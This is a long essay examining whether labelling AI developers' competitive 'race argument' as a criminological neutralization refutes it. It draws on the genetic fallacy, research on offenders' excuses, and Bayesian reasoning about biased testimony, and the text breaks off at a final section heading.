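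The father is right about triangles, and the mother could have checked his claim with a ruler. She might also be right that he talks about geometry because he is a man who likes lecturing his wife, but that motive would not make his claim false.

In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis compares testing a belief to checking a sum, which you can do only by working through it yourself. If the sum turns out wrong, he has no objection to looking for a psychological explanation of the mistake.

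Few of Sykes and Matza's readers in 1957 would have doubted that stealing cars was wrong, so they could explain how boys brought themselves to do it without first arguing that it was wrong. A critic who applies their theory to AI can't count on the same agreement. People disagree about whether anyone should be building these systems, so she has to argue that building them is wrong before she explains how people bring themselves to do it.

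### From "neutralization" to "false"

Suppose that a critic does want to go straight from the label to the verdict. Her reasoning needs three lines:

1. The race argument is a neutralization.
2. Every neutralization has at least one false premise.
3. So the race argument has at least one false premise.

This argument is valid, but its second line is false. A boy who blames his neighborhood for his thefts may be right about the neighborhood. If a critic leaves the second line out and just says "that's just a neutralization", her conclusion no longer follows.

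Ward takes apart an argument of the same shape. Andy says that someone is closely watching everything he does. He says so because he has paranoid schizophrenia, so what he says is false. But people who care about Andy, knowing that he is ill, may well be keeping a close eye on him, in which case his illness makes the claim more likely to be true. To rescue the argument, we would have to add that whatever people believe because of schizophrenia is false, and Andy could be a counterexample. (Ward also imagines a man who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child.)

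Even the weaker claim that most neutralizations have a false premise is hard to support, because an unreliable way of forming beliefs can still produce many true ones. Klement's example is consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is still right about half the time. To conclude that a belief is probably false, we would have to know that it came from what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, such as believing the opposite of whatever experts say. Klement classes wishful thinking with the Magic 8-Ball, as unreliable but not anti-reliable.

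One of his exceptions may help the critic, though. He counts trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction as anti-reliable, presumably because there are so many ways for the details to be wrong. The race argument has five premises. If each had been picked without regard to the truth, with an even chance of being right each time, the chance of all five being right would be 1 in 32. But people don't pick premises at random, and an obviously false excuse doesn't soothe anyone for long, so people who want an excuse have some incentive to find one that holds up. Besides, the odds are long because there are five premises, and a disinterested professor who made five claims without evidence would face the same odds.

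### Unjustified, insincere or unchecked

The label might still support the weaker conclusion that developers are unjustified in believing the race argument, whether or not it is true. A debunking argument for that conclusion needs both a causal story about the belief and the premise that developers have no other adequate support for it. But people can acquire support after they form a belief. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, recalls that the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists have since gathered so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Similarly, an engineer might have accepted the race argument because she wanted a job, and then spent years studying what rival companies do. She could now have good grounds for the belief, even though wanting a job originally caused it.

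It can also be hard to say where a belief came from without taking sides. Srinivasan imagines someone who dismisses her feminism as the product of a left-wing education. She replies that her views rest on reflection about women's experiences, not just on what her teachers told her. Her opponent answers that she assumes her feminism is right when she calls this the better method. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to settle which description of the method is right.

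An AI executive could answer his critics in the same way. If they say he believes whatever lets him keep building, he could reply that his belief comes from ten years of competing with his rivals. If his main rival stopped work and he promptly found another reason to continue, that would be some evidence for the critics' description. Without such evidence, we have to examine his experience to find out whether it supports his belief, which means assessing the argument itself.

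A critic who calls developers insincere must show that they don't believe what they say. The original theory suggests the opposite, since it holds that people who neutralize believe their own excuses. Kaptein and van Helvoort define neutralization more broadly, to include people who misrepresent the facts "to themselves or to others", so a lie to a regulator could count. But the critic would still need evidence of what the developer privately believes, such as a memo that contradicts his testimony.

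Proving that someone who makes the race argument is insincere would not refute it. Klement describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. We may think less of her, but her position could be correct. If she had lost campaign contributions by taking it, we might admire her courage, but she could still be mistaken. Similarly, when an engineer gives up a large salary to protest against the AI race, his sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show what rivals would do.

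The weakest conclusion is that somebody should check the argument. Ward thinks this is the proper use of reasoning from origins. If a drug company pays for a study that favors its drug, the funding doesn't show that the results are wrong, but it is a good reason to check the methods more carefully. This conclusion requires only two modest extra premises, that interests of this kind sometimes lead people to accept claims too easily and that nobody has yet done enough checking. Both seem true of the race argument.

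An argument's origin can also help a checker decide where to look. In a comment below *The Genetic Fallacy*, a reader imagines an honest scientist at a drug company who sets out to show that a new drug doesn't cause one side effect. She succeeds, but misses a different side effect because nearly all her effort went into the first. An AI company could likewise study its rivals' progress carefully and never seriously study how a pause would affect those rivals. Someone who checked only the company's completed work might find nothing wrong with it.

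Anyone checking an argument also has to examine its premises one at a time. Ward gives the example of Jason, who thinks that dolphins are fish because his teachers told him that every animal in the ocean is a fish. The teachers' ignorance is a reason to doubt what they told him, but not the logic that leads from it to his conclusion. A critic who calls the whole race argument a neutralization hasn't yet said which premise she doubts.

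### Assuming that racing is wrong

Both the catalog of neutralizations and the original theory assume that the behavior being justified is deviant. Sykes and Matza introduce their techniques as "justifications of deviant behavior", so a critic who applies their label to the race argument has already judged building risky AI to be deviant and can't use the label to prove it.

The wording of a justification can't show whether it is a neutralization. In Kaptein and van Helvoort's model, one of the two basic ways of escaping guilt is to say "It is not deviant", and innocent people say this too. If a stranger accuses you of stealing a bicycle and you say "but this is my bicycle", nobody can tell whether you are neutralizing without finding out whose bicycle it is.

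A critic might try to avoid the circle by using "deviant" as sociologists often do, for whatever a society disapproves of, rightly or wrongly. But in that sense, a neutralization can be correct. An American in the 1850s who generally respected the law but hid people escaping from slavery was breaking federal law. If he said that he owed it to the people he was hiding, he was neutralizing by appealing to a higher loyalty, and he was right. The race argument about AI could likewise be both a neutralization and a good argument. The critic can rule this out by using "deviant" to mean "wrong", but then she has assumed her conclusion.

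She may reply that she is using the word neutrally, for any justification that quiets a person's conscience, whatever its merits. Srinivasan traces a respectable tradition of studying beliefs this way, from Nietzsche through Foucault to present-day writers who ask what effects an idea has and whose power it serves, and leave aside whether it is true. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, argues that talk of human rights has helped legitimate Western intervention in other countries and has left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that this blames human rights for people's failures to put them into practice. Srinivasan answers that Moyn is describing the function of human rights talk. He could be right about that even if human rights are real.

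In its neutral sense, "neutralization" may well describe the race argument, but it also describes a surgeon's reason for operating. She accepts the general rule against cutting people, but operates with a clear conscience because she believes that the operation will help and the patient has agreed to it. Any good justification for doing something normally forbidden will quiet the conscience of anyone who believes it. So a critic who has shown that the race argument is a neutralization in this sense still has to say whether it is a good justification.

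Research that takes no position on whether AI race arguments are true can still be worth doing. If senators stop considering a treaty after hearing these arguments, that is a reason to put treaties back on the agenda, even if everything they heard was true.

The circularity charge doesn't apply to critics who have separate grounds for thinking that racing is wrong. They can give those grounds first and then use the theory to explain how decent people come to take part, which is the order Lewis recommends. Developers already accept part of the critics' case, since they agree that endangering strangers is generally wrong and that they therefore owe those strangers a justification. That obligation comes from the danger and doesn't depend on Sykes and Matza's theory.

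### Motives on both sides

Critics of AI companies have motives too, and developers can question them. They might say that their critics enjoy being prophets of doom, or resent people who are richer than they are. Sykes and Matza called this "condemnation of the condemners" and remarked that a delinquent who does it has changed the subject of the conversation. A critic who answers the race argument by talking about developers' motives has also changed the subject. Both sides could keep discussing motives without learning anything new about whether rivals would slow down.

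In lines quoted by a reader in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis writes that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. The Bulverist grants that he himself has reasons but attributes his opponent's beliefs only to other kinds of causes. The opinion that race arguments are mere neutralizations can also be convenient, because it spares the person who holds it the tedious and uncertain work of estimating how a Chinese laboratory would respond to an American pause. Convenience doesn't make either that opinion or the race argument false.

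Srinivasan makes a related objection to people who try to debunk moral or religious beliefs by tracing them to an accident of upbringing. The principles of knowledge that these debunkers rely on have accidental origins too. She observes, for example, that philosophers are more likely to accept one popular principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. Critics of AI companies can avoid this objection if they complain only about large financial stakes, and not about accidental histories in general.

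In some disputes, both sides have tainted sources. Boudry, in his essay for the Blog of the APA, points out that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler, who hated tobacco, gave his own money to an institute that studied its dangers. When Western countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up the Nazi precedent. Anyone who tried to settle the matter by comparing motives would have had to weigh Hitler's against the cigarette companies', but this was unnecessary because the evidence that smoking is harmful was overwhelming.

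### When a belief's history does count

Boudry thinks that people make too much of the genetic fallacy, because we rarely have evidence as good as that. He concedes that debunking arguments are never deductively valid, but says that deduction is of limited use in real life. He also describes a more ambitious kind of debunking. Some researchers think that our brains are too quick to detect other agents, since for our ancestors a false alarm did less harm than a missed enemy. Boudry argues that this helps to explain both why people believe in gods and why they find arguments for God's existence so persuasive.

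A critic could similarly argue that self-interest explains why AI developers find the premises of the race argument plausible, as well as why they accept its conclusion. If she is right, they can't defend the argument by appealing to how plausible its premises seem to them. They can still defend it with evidence that people with nothing to gain find just as convincing.

According to Klement, we can infer from a belief's origins that it is true, or probably true, if the fact itself helped cause the belief or if we formed the belief by a reliable method. Often we have to guess at the method. Writing before the 2004 Olympics, Klement imagines being sure that they will take place in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He knows he doesn't form such beliefs at random, so the best explanation of his confidence is that he read it in a newspaper or an equally reliable source. He can therefore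 trust the belief.

Such an inference is only as good as the explanation it relies on. In Klement's example, you have just finished an intricate proof of a surprising theorem. You wonder whether you really proved it, then reason that you are a careful mathematician, so the best explanation of your conviction is that the proof works. A friend reminds you that you were under great stress when you accepted the proof, and under pressure to publish. Your friend is reasoning from the origins of your belief and commits no fallacy, since your conviction is now weaker evidence that the proof works. But your friend hasn't found a mistake in the proof, and the sensible response is to check it again line by line.

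AI developers, too, sometimes need reminding that an argument's origin does not decide its truth. If they say that the people who understand the technology best have thought hard about the race and decided to stay in it, they are offering that decision as evidence for staying in. A critic can fairly reply that money and excitement explain the decision just as well. If she is right, the decision is poor evidence, and anyone who wants to know whether developers should stay in the race will have to examine the argument's premises.

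Yudkowsky finds it strange, at first sight, to call reasoning from origins a fallacy, because we trust a chess computer's move that we can't evaluate when we know how the program searches for moves. He thinks the fallacy is treating an accusation about origins as if it settled the issue when people have offered other justifications. Where technical arguments exist, he gives them priority over psychoanalyzing the people who make them. He likes a commenter's suggestion to call the legitimate use of origins "the genetic heuristic".

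His advice is again partly for the believer herself. People change their minds less often than they think, so they tend to keep ideas they got from sources they no longer trust. A developer who realizes that she first accepted the race argument because of a recruiter's pitch should try hard to rethink it. It would also be a mistake for her to conclude from this that racing must be wrong, since bad sources aren't reliably wrong.

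Anyone who treats "it's a neutralization" as a refutation, or as a substitute for discussing the premises, therefore commits the genetic fallacy. But a critic can still point to developers' motives as a reason to trust their confidence less or to check their work. Developers can't dismiss that criticism by citing the fallacy, because the race argument as a whole has far less evidence behind it than the benzene ring or the harm of smoking. Khlaaf's remark that race talk is a cover would be a fair explanation of a mistake she had already shown, but it would not refute the race argument, because a company can also use a true claim as a cover.

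## The case that excuses can be sincere, ordinary and accurate

Criminologists have studied thousands of offenders since 1957, and their results don't support the idea that an excuse is always a bad sign. Critics who borrow the word "neutralization" from criminology often assume that it is.

In 2005, Maruna and Copes reviewed half a century of research on Sykes and Matza's neutralization theory and concluded that it was badly underdeveloped and had received only mixed support. They thought one reason was that researchers had used the theory to explain why people start committing crimes, which makes little sense if people can't neutralize something they haven't done yet. In their view, neutralization helps explain why some people keep offending and others stop.

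Dickinson and Jacques (2019), in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, describe how someone could commit a first offense and then find a justification for it, which eases the guilt he would otherwise expect to feel about the next one. According to Kaptein and van Helvoort, Maruna and Copes warned that many neutralization techniques overlap, which may be why studies of them disagree. If a boy says that the store he stole from cheats its customers and bribes the police, two researchers could easily file his remark under different techniques.

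The revised theory fits AI companies better than the original does. A company trains one model after another, and each one raises the question of whether the company should train it. A founder who had never heard the race argument when she started might rely on it by her fourth model.

Maruna and Copes also reject two common ideas: that all excuses and justifications are "bad", and that reform means accepting complete responsibility for what one did. "Bad" could mean "false" here, but since they mention it together with reform, they seem to be denying that excuses always make it harder to reform. An excuse could be harmless in that sense and still be untrue, so neither side in the AI debate can cite this conclusion as evidence about whether the race argument is correct.

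### Three things under one name

People who run treatment programs for offenders often call excuses "cognitive distortions" and try to get rid of them. Maruna and Mann (2006), in *A fundamental attribution error?*, object that this term covers three different things: attitudes that support offending, a person's thinking during the offense, and the excuses he makes afterwards. A burglar might believe that stealing from rich people is fine. He might tell himself as he climbs through a window that the insurance will pay, and later tell a judge that he was drunk. His attitude to rich people could well lead him to steal again, but his excuse to the judge may be only what people say when they are in trouble.

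Maruna and Mann write that the relationship between such after-the-fact explanations and future crime is "not at all clear". They want treatment to focus on the attitudes that research has linked to reoffending.

Outside the courts, they point out, people regard excuse-making as normal and healthy, and often reward it. You expect a late colleague to blame the traffic, and you would probably like him less if he said your meeting wasn't worth getting up for. Excuses may also help the people who make them. Farmer, McAlinden and Maruna (2016), in *Sex Offending and Situational Motivation*, cite research suggesting that people who blame their failures on outside causes have better self-esteem and mental health, and are more likely to persist at difficult tasks. A learner who blames the rain for a failed driving test has less reason to give up than one who decides she is a hopeless driver.

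The title of Maruna and Mann's paper refers to the "fundamental attribution error", psychologists' name for the habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character and underrating their circumstances. Maruna and Mann point out that behavior often does have external causes. If a man says he only gets into fights when he has been drinking, a therapist who dismisses this as a "distortion" may have made a bigger mistake than he has. They suggest treating excuses as clues to what puts a person at risk, which here would mean asking about the drinking.

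Critics of AI companies can make the same error by assuming that an executive who says competition forces her to hurry is motivated only by greed. Her company does have rivals and investors, and a more scrupulous replacement would face the same ones.

Developers can make this error about their rivals, too. Suppose an American executive thinks she is rushing because of her circumstances, but that a Chinese laboratory is rushing because of the kind of people who run it. The laboratory may be rushing because she is. In that case, it might slow down if she did, which makes the replacement premise doubtful.

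If we treat "competition leaves us no choice" as a clue, it suggests that competition is what we should change. Farmer and colleagues note that some criminologists would rather change the settings where crimes happen than reform offenders, and that even small changes of this kind have reduced crime rates considerably. So a developer whose excuse is accurate gives everyone a reason to look for a law or treaty that would ease the pressure. If such a law or treaty would work, the race argument's premise that there is no alternative is false, even though her excuse is true.

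### Do people who make excuses offend again?

The best-known evidence that some excuses are not a danger sign comes from research on sexual offenders. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2005), in *The Characteristics of Persistent Sexual Offenders*, combined 82 studies that had followed a total of 29,450 people, for five to six years on average. About 14% of them were caught committing another sexual offense. (The true figure is higher, since the authorities don't detect every crime.)

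To measure how well a trait predicts reoffending, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon used a statistic called *d*:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *S*

Here *M*₁ is the average score on the trait among people who reoffended, *M*₂ is the average among those who didn't, and *S* is the typical spread of scores within the two groups. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Nine studies, covering 1,780 people in total, measured denial of the crime, for which *d* was 0.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.19, so there could be a slight link in either direction, but it probably falls below the conventional threshold for a "small" effect. The *d* was 0.39 for sexual preoccupations, 0.37 for general problems with self-control, and 0.16 for attitudes such as tolerance of sexual crime. This fits Maruna and Mann's advice to worry more about attitudes than about excuses.

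Denial, as the studies measured it, may be a poor guide to what people really think. Courts are lenient to offenders who show remorse, so an offender has a reason to show it whether he feels it or not. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon mention that sincere remorse is difficult to assess in such settings. They also remark that someone who minimizes his crime is at least indicating that sexual offending is wrong. Sykes and Matza's delinquents likewise indicated that theft was wrong when they made excuses for it instead of praising it.

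Other studies have mixed results. Langton, in *Denial and minimization among sexual offenders*, reports on 436 people followed for more than five years on average. Denial and minimization did not predict sexual reoffending in the group as a whole, even after allowing for psychopathic traits and whether people had completed treatment. But Nunes, Hanson and colleagues (2007), in *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*, found that denial did predict reoffending for some offenders. Farmer and colleagues cite a British study by Roger Hood and others in which prisoners whom a parole board judged to be "in denial" were less likely to reoffend than those who took responsibility. An average effect close to zero could therefore combine opposite effects in different people.

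For violence among teenagers, the evidence favors the critic more. Dickinson and Jacques find little support for the idea that neutralizations come before a first offense, but they note an exception, a 1994 study by the criminologist Robert Agnew. Agnew used the National Youth Survey, which first interviewed a national sample of Americans when they were 11 to 17 and repeated the survey in each of the next two years, with 1,626 taking part in the third round. Only a small percentage approved of violence in general, but a large percentage accepted justifications for it in particular situations, mostly on the ground that the victim deserved it. Agnew concluded that accepting these justifications contributed to violent behavior, most of all among teenagers who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. Sykes and Matza's theory predicts this, because a person who doesn't object to violence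 doesn't need to justify it.

Psychologists study something very similar to neutralization under the name "moral disengagement", the ways people switch off their own moral standards to do something those standards forbid. *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* reports two large reviews of this research, one covering 20 articles about crime and the other 41 papers about aggression. Each found an average correlation of 0.35. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon note that *d* is roughly twice the correlation for the same data, so 0.35 would correspond to a *d* of about 0.7, compared with 0.02 for denial.

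These studies differ in their participants and outcomes, but much of the gap may come from what the researchers asked. In questionnaires on moral disengagement, people say whether they agree with general statements, such as that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. Someone who agrees is expressing a standing attitude rather than excusing a specific past event.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the attitudes or the behavior came first. *Rationalizing Delinquency*, a study that followed 626 young people in New Hampshire, found that each had some effect on the other, but that the effect of behavior on attitudes was much larger. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a recent review, describes research on 1,169 serious juvenile offenders in which declines in moral disengagement accompanied declines in antisocial behavior. It also cites newer work in which the two reinforced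 each other as young people grew up.

This gives some support to the critic's account of where developers' beliefs come from. If people come to approve of what they are already doing, someone who has spent five years building AI systems may find the race argument more convincing than she did at the start, even if she has learned nothing new about her rivals.

A critic could also point to "advantageous comparison", a form of moral disengagement in which a person makes his conduct look acceptable by comparing it with something worse. In *Moral Disengagement in Adolescent Offenders*, repeat offenders scored higher on every form of moral disengagement, and advantageous comparison and dehumanizing the victim had the strongest links to reoffending. The race argument makes an advantageous comparison when it says the outcome would be worse if only our rivals took part. But a doctor also makes one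 when prescribing chemotherapy on the grounds that the toxic drug will do less harm than the tumor.

The research on reoffending doesn't measure how often excuses are true, because the researchers weren't trying to find out. Agnew's data record whether a teenager agreed that certain people deserve a beating, but not what any victim had done.

### Realistic offenders and hopeful ex-offenders

In the 1990s, Maruna began interviewing former prisoners in Liverpool to find out how people give up crime. He and his colleagues compared people who had been going straight for at least a year with people who were still committing crimes and had no immediate plans to stop. The two groups had similar backgrounds (Maruna, Porter and Carvalho, 2004, *The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice*). Most had left school at 16 without qualifications and first gone to prison at 20, and they were now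 about 30. The interviewers asked them to tell their life stories, and two coders who didn't know which group each person was in counted the excuses and justifications, along with other themes.

Maruna and colleagues wanted to see whether people who had stopped offending shared ways of thinking that set them apart from active offenders. Much of what the active offenders said struck the researchers as "quite level-headed", and they thought many of them would have made exceptional sociologists. The offenders talked about poverty, stigma and criminal friends, and one 28-year-old man said he was back to crime because he would never get "a straight, decent job".

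The people who had stopped offending told the less realistic stories. They admitted their crimes but said the person who committed them "wasn't the real me". They found a purpose in wasted years, such as warning a brother's children not to follow their example. Some described going straight as rebellion against a system that wanted them to fail. Maruna and colleagues call these "positive illusions", a term from the psychologist Shelley Taylor, and think people may need them to give up crime. Maruna also argues in *Making Good* that ex-offenders have to develop a coherent identity as decent people, which includes making sense of their criminal past.

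In a separate analysis, Maruna compared how 55 people who had stopped offending and 34 active offenders explained events in their lives. Those who had stopped attributed bad events to outside causes that had since passed. The active offenders tended to attribute them to something permanent in themselves. This is a little hard to reconcile with their talk of poverty and stigma, but both kinds of explanation treat the cause as lasting. The difference between the groups remained after Maruna controlled for age, employment, drug use and previous convictions.

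The study is small, as it acknowledges, and most of the former prisoners interviewed were somewhere between the two groups. Interviews at a single point in time also can't show whether a hopeful story helps people stop offending or whether having stopped makes a hopeful story easier to believe. Still, the interviews are a good reason not to assume that accurate beliefs and good behavior go together. The man who said he would never get a decent job may have been right about local employers, but his belief also gave him a reason not to apply. People in the AI industry who say that nobody can stop the race may be equally realistic, and they too have less reason to try.

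Farmer and colleagues found similar excuses among 32 men in England and Wales with convictions for sexual offenses against children. They classed 25 as having stopped, generally because the men had gone several years without a new conviction. Of those 25, 20 attributed their crimes mainly to circumstances. Some had been depressed or had just lost a partner. Others said someone had left a child in their care and they hadn't planned what followed.

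Farmer and colleagues consider three ways of understanding these accounts. The accounts could be accurate, because opportunity and personal crisis do play a part in such crimes. They could be distortions that make another offense more likely, as therapists have often assumed. Or the circumstances could be real, but the men focus on them rather than on their own part to protect themselves from guilt. Farmer and colleagues lean toward the third explanation and think this focus may have helped the men stop. They did not check whether the accounts were true, and they say their argument holds either way.

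A race argument could work the same way. Everything a developer says about her rivals might be correct, but she might still be avoiding guilt by talking about them instead of her own part in speeding up the race. To answer her, a critic would have to supply what she left out.

An excuse can be accurate without justifying the act. A man in this study may be right that he was depressed and lonely when he abused a child, but that does not make the abuse permissible.

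### Sincere, accurate, useful, sufficient

When people call something "just an excuse", they may mean that the speaker doesn't believe it, that it isn't true, that the speaker uses it to feel better, or that it isn't good enough. An excuse can have any of these faults without the others.

Suppose Nora has promised to drive her father to a nine o'clock hospital appointment. She arrives at ten, and he misses it. She says, "I couldn't have been here in time, because the bridge was closed."

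| What happened | Does she believe it? | Is it true? | Does it ease her conscience? | Does it clear her of blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She left home on time and found the bridge closed without warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but she feels terrible anyway | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| She relied on an official notice that turned out to be wrong | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| The city had announced the closure all week, and she never checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
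| She overslept and made the story up, but the bridge really was closed | No | Yes | No | Debatable |

In the last case Nora is lying, but what she says is correct. Even if she had got up on time, she wouldn't have reached her father by nine. Similarly, an AI executive could tell a Senate committee that her rivals would never slow down while privately expecting that they will, and her testimony could be correct by accident.

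If Nora trusted an official notice that was wrong, we probably wouldn't blame her, though her father still misses his appointment. Similarly, a developer with good grounds for thinking rivals won't slow down is less to blame if she is mistaken. But that doesn't help the people she puts in danger, who have more reason to care whether her belief is true than whether she formed it honestly.

Research on excuses mostly concerns the fourth column, or what follows from it, such as whether a person offends again. Even sincerity has proved hard to study. *Making Sense, Making Good, or Making Meaning?* says it is unclear whether offenders use distortions consciously as excuses or unconsciously to protect themselves from guilt and shame. A false account also doesn't have to be a lie. Eyewitness research shows that people reconstruct their memories, and *Are the cognitive distortions of child molesters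 in need of treatment?* uses this finding to question whether therapists should insist that an offender's account match the victim's.

Showing that the race argument comforts the people who make it does not establish whether they sincerely believe it or whether it is accurate.

### From offenders to AI developers

Much of this research applies poorly to AI. The excuses in it are mostly about a person's own past, and a man usually knows whether he had lost his job or was drinking heavily. An American executive has no comparable knowledge of what a Chinese laboratory would do if she paused, so her sincerity is weaker evidence that she is right.

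The researchers also studied individuals, while some of the most important versions of the race argument appear in company documents. Several people may work on such a document, and some may believe it more than others. Whether the company is sincere may therefore have no single answer, although a critic can still ask whether a particular executive is sincere.

People don't always think they have anything to feel guilty about. Dickinson and Jacques drew on interviews with 63 drug sellers around St. Louis and Atlanta. Those who sold marijuana, LSD or mushrooms rarely expressed guilt, and one said, "I don't believe what I am doing is wrong." The St. Louis sellers of drugs such as heroin, crack and methamphetamine did feel guilty about the harm to their customers. But earlier research had found that people sometimes use neutralizations without feeling guilty, to keep a good opinion of themselves.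 According to the criminologist Volkan Topalli, hardened street offenders even justify themselves to avoid the consequences of showing mercy.

AI developers probably vary at least as much as drug sellers do. One researcher may worry a great deal about the risks and depend on the race argument. Another may think that training a large model is no worse than designing a car, and mention the race only when a journalist asks. The critic's theory fits the first researcher better than the second.

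Another difference favors the critic. The case for tolerating excuses in criminal justice rests largely on people who have stopped offending, or whom others are trying to help stop. If "that wasn't the real me" keeps a former burglar out of other people's houses, a probation officer may reasonably tolerate the excuse. Developers, however, use the race argument to justify continuing. A probation officer would not tolerate a burglar's excuse that he would keep burgling because other burglars would otherwise empty the same houses, even if he was right about them.

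Maruna and Mann recommend that therapists spend less effort on making offenders take responsibility for the past and more on helping them take responsibility for the future. Critics could treat AI developers similarly. Anyone can ask an executive what she will do if her rivals offer to stop, even though it may be impossible to find out whether she founded her company out of ambition or out of fear of those rivals.

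## How far a suspect motive should lower confidence

An AI executive's motives matter little when she says that rivals are building powerful AI, because anyone can check that. But the public mostly has to take her word that her own company is the careful one, so her motives matter a good deal there.

Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *Argument Screens Off Authority* why the speaker matters less once listeners can see the evidence. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's claim 10%. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

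Yudkowsky compares this to a sidewalk with a sprinkler beside it. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery, and the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and looking at a clock won't change that, because the time affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth about rocks affects an expert's opinion only through the evidence she has seen:

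truth → evidence → expert's opinion

A listener who has all of that evidence therefore learns nothing more from the opinion:

*P*(truth | evidence, opinion) = *P*(truth | evidence)

Once we have all the evidence relevant to a claim, neither the speaker's fame nor her bad reputation should change our confidence in it. The technical name for this is "screening off". For example, if an executive has shown us everything that bears on what her rivals would do, we learn nothing more about them from her greed.

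In practice, the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them, as the economist Robin Hanson points out in a comment below the essay. Yudkowsky says that nobody can do entirely without authority. An expert is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and it may take thirty years of experience to judge whether one step in an argument is sound. According to another comment, global warming involves so many relevant observations that a layperson who tries to check them will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority. Predicting how a foreign government would respond to an American pause may be similar.

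### What the public has to take on trust

A developer making the race argument may cite capabilities her company hasn't published, private intelligence about rivals, or her own future restraint. Outsiders could check the capabilities if the company let them test its models in confidence. Intelligence about rivals is harder to share, since publishing it might expose whoever supplied it. Nobody, including the developer, can observe future restraint yet. Anthropic has publicly promised to delay its work in some circumstances if it has a significant lead, but readers have to trust the company to recognize such a lead and to keep its word when waiting would be expensive.

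Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains when a speaker's interests or character should count. If we have to accept a premise on her say-so and know she has a vested interest, we can reasonably withhold belief. Her character is irrelevant if we can judge the premise without her. Bondy imagines a mother with two daughters, Marla, who often makes things up, and Carla, who never has as far as her mother knows. Marla says Carla stole her shoes, and Carla says she was asleep. The mother has only their word, so she is right to believe Carla. If she had been sitting beside Carla's bed all afternoon, she wouldn't need to think about either girl's record.

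### An example with invented numbers

How much support should we withdraw when we discover a motive? Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, approach questions like this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The important quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a person would make a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that she would make it if it were false:

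odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

If she would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and her saying it should change nothing.

The replacement premise is that a developer would not reduce or usefully delay the danger by staying out. Suppose we start out thinking this is 50% likely. The figures below are made up for illustration.

| What we hear | Chance of hearing it if the premise is true | Chance of hearing it if the premise is false | Our confidence afterwards |
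|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert asserts the premise | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| An interested developer asserts it | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| An interested developer denies it | 5% | 10% | 33% |

The 51% comes from a hypothetical set of 200 cases, with the premise true in half of them. The developer asserts it in 95 of the 100 cases where it is true and in 90 of the 100 where it is false. She is therefore right in 95 of 185 assertions, or 51%.

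Now suppose a reader mistakes the developer for a disinterested expert. His confidence in the premise rises to 80%. When he learns who pays her, it should fall to 51%, about where it was before she spoke. A drop that big may feel like a refutation, but he has only lost a reason to believe the premise and hasn't gained a reason to disbelieve it.

Barron (2001), in *Bias, Bayes, and Group Psychology*, defends this point against the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober imagines drawing a slip marked 78 from an urn of a hundred numbered slips and announcing to his class that exactly 78 people are present. He thinks the announcement is probably false because of the way he arrived at it. Barron replies that drawing the slip doesn't change the probability, and that the announcement is probably false because few classes have exactly 78 people. If the university required every class to have 78, the announcement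 would be true even though it came from an urn.

The exception is a source who is reliably wrong, like Klement's "anti-reliable" processes. In the example, the developer would have to be more likely to assert the replacement premise when it was false than when it was true. She might not bother to say that her rivals would continue when this was obvious, but insist on it most loudly when they were wavering. A critic would need evidence that she behaves this way, and the fact that she has investors doesn't provide it.

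Not everybody starts at 50%, either. A reader who already has good grounds for thinking the premise 75% likely should move to 76% after hearing the developer assert it, and the developer's bias gives him no reason to become undecided.

The critic's case depends mostly on the 90%, the chance that the developer would assert the premise even if it were false. If that figure were 60%, her word would raise our confidence to 61%. The laboratory experiments on self-serving beliefs can't supply this figure, since their results conflict even on the direction of the bias. Some biases also hardly matter. Barron compares two people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. One calls every chick male, so his verdicts are worthless. The other identifies every male correctly and mistakes only 1% of the females for males. She is biased too, but if half the chicks are male, 99% of those she calls male are male.

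Even if five developers assert the premise, each as biased as the developer in the table, our confidence rises to only 57%. That figure holds only if they formed their views independently, and people who work in the same industry probably didn't.

Evidence from elsewhere can do much more. Suppose somebody with no stake in the matter finds evidence that is five times likelier if the premise is true than if it is false. Our confidence then goes from 51% to 84%. It would have reached 83% if the developer had never said a word. So a critic may be right to disregard her testimony completely and still have to accept what she said. (Whether there is any such evidence about the replacement premise is a separate question.)

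Barron also warns against "double discounting". Suppose a critic finds the race argument implausible, concludes that developers must be fooling themselves to believe it, and then lowers her confidence in it further because they are fooling themselves. She has counted its implausibility twice. To avoid this, she needs evidence of the developers' bias that doesn't depend on her low opinion of their argument.

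### Saying what doesn't suit you

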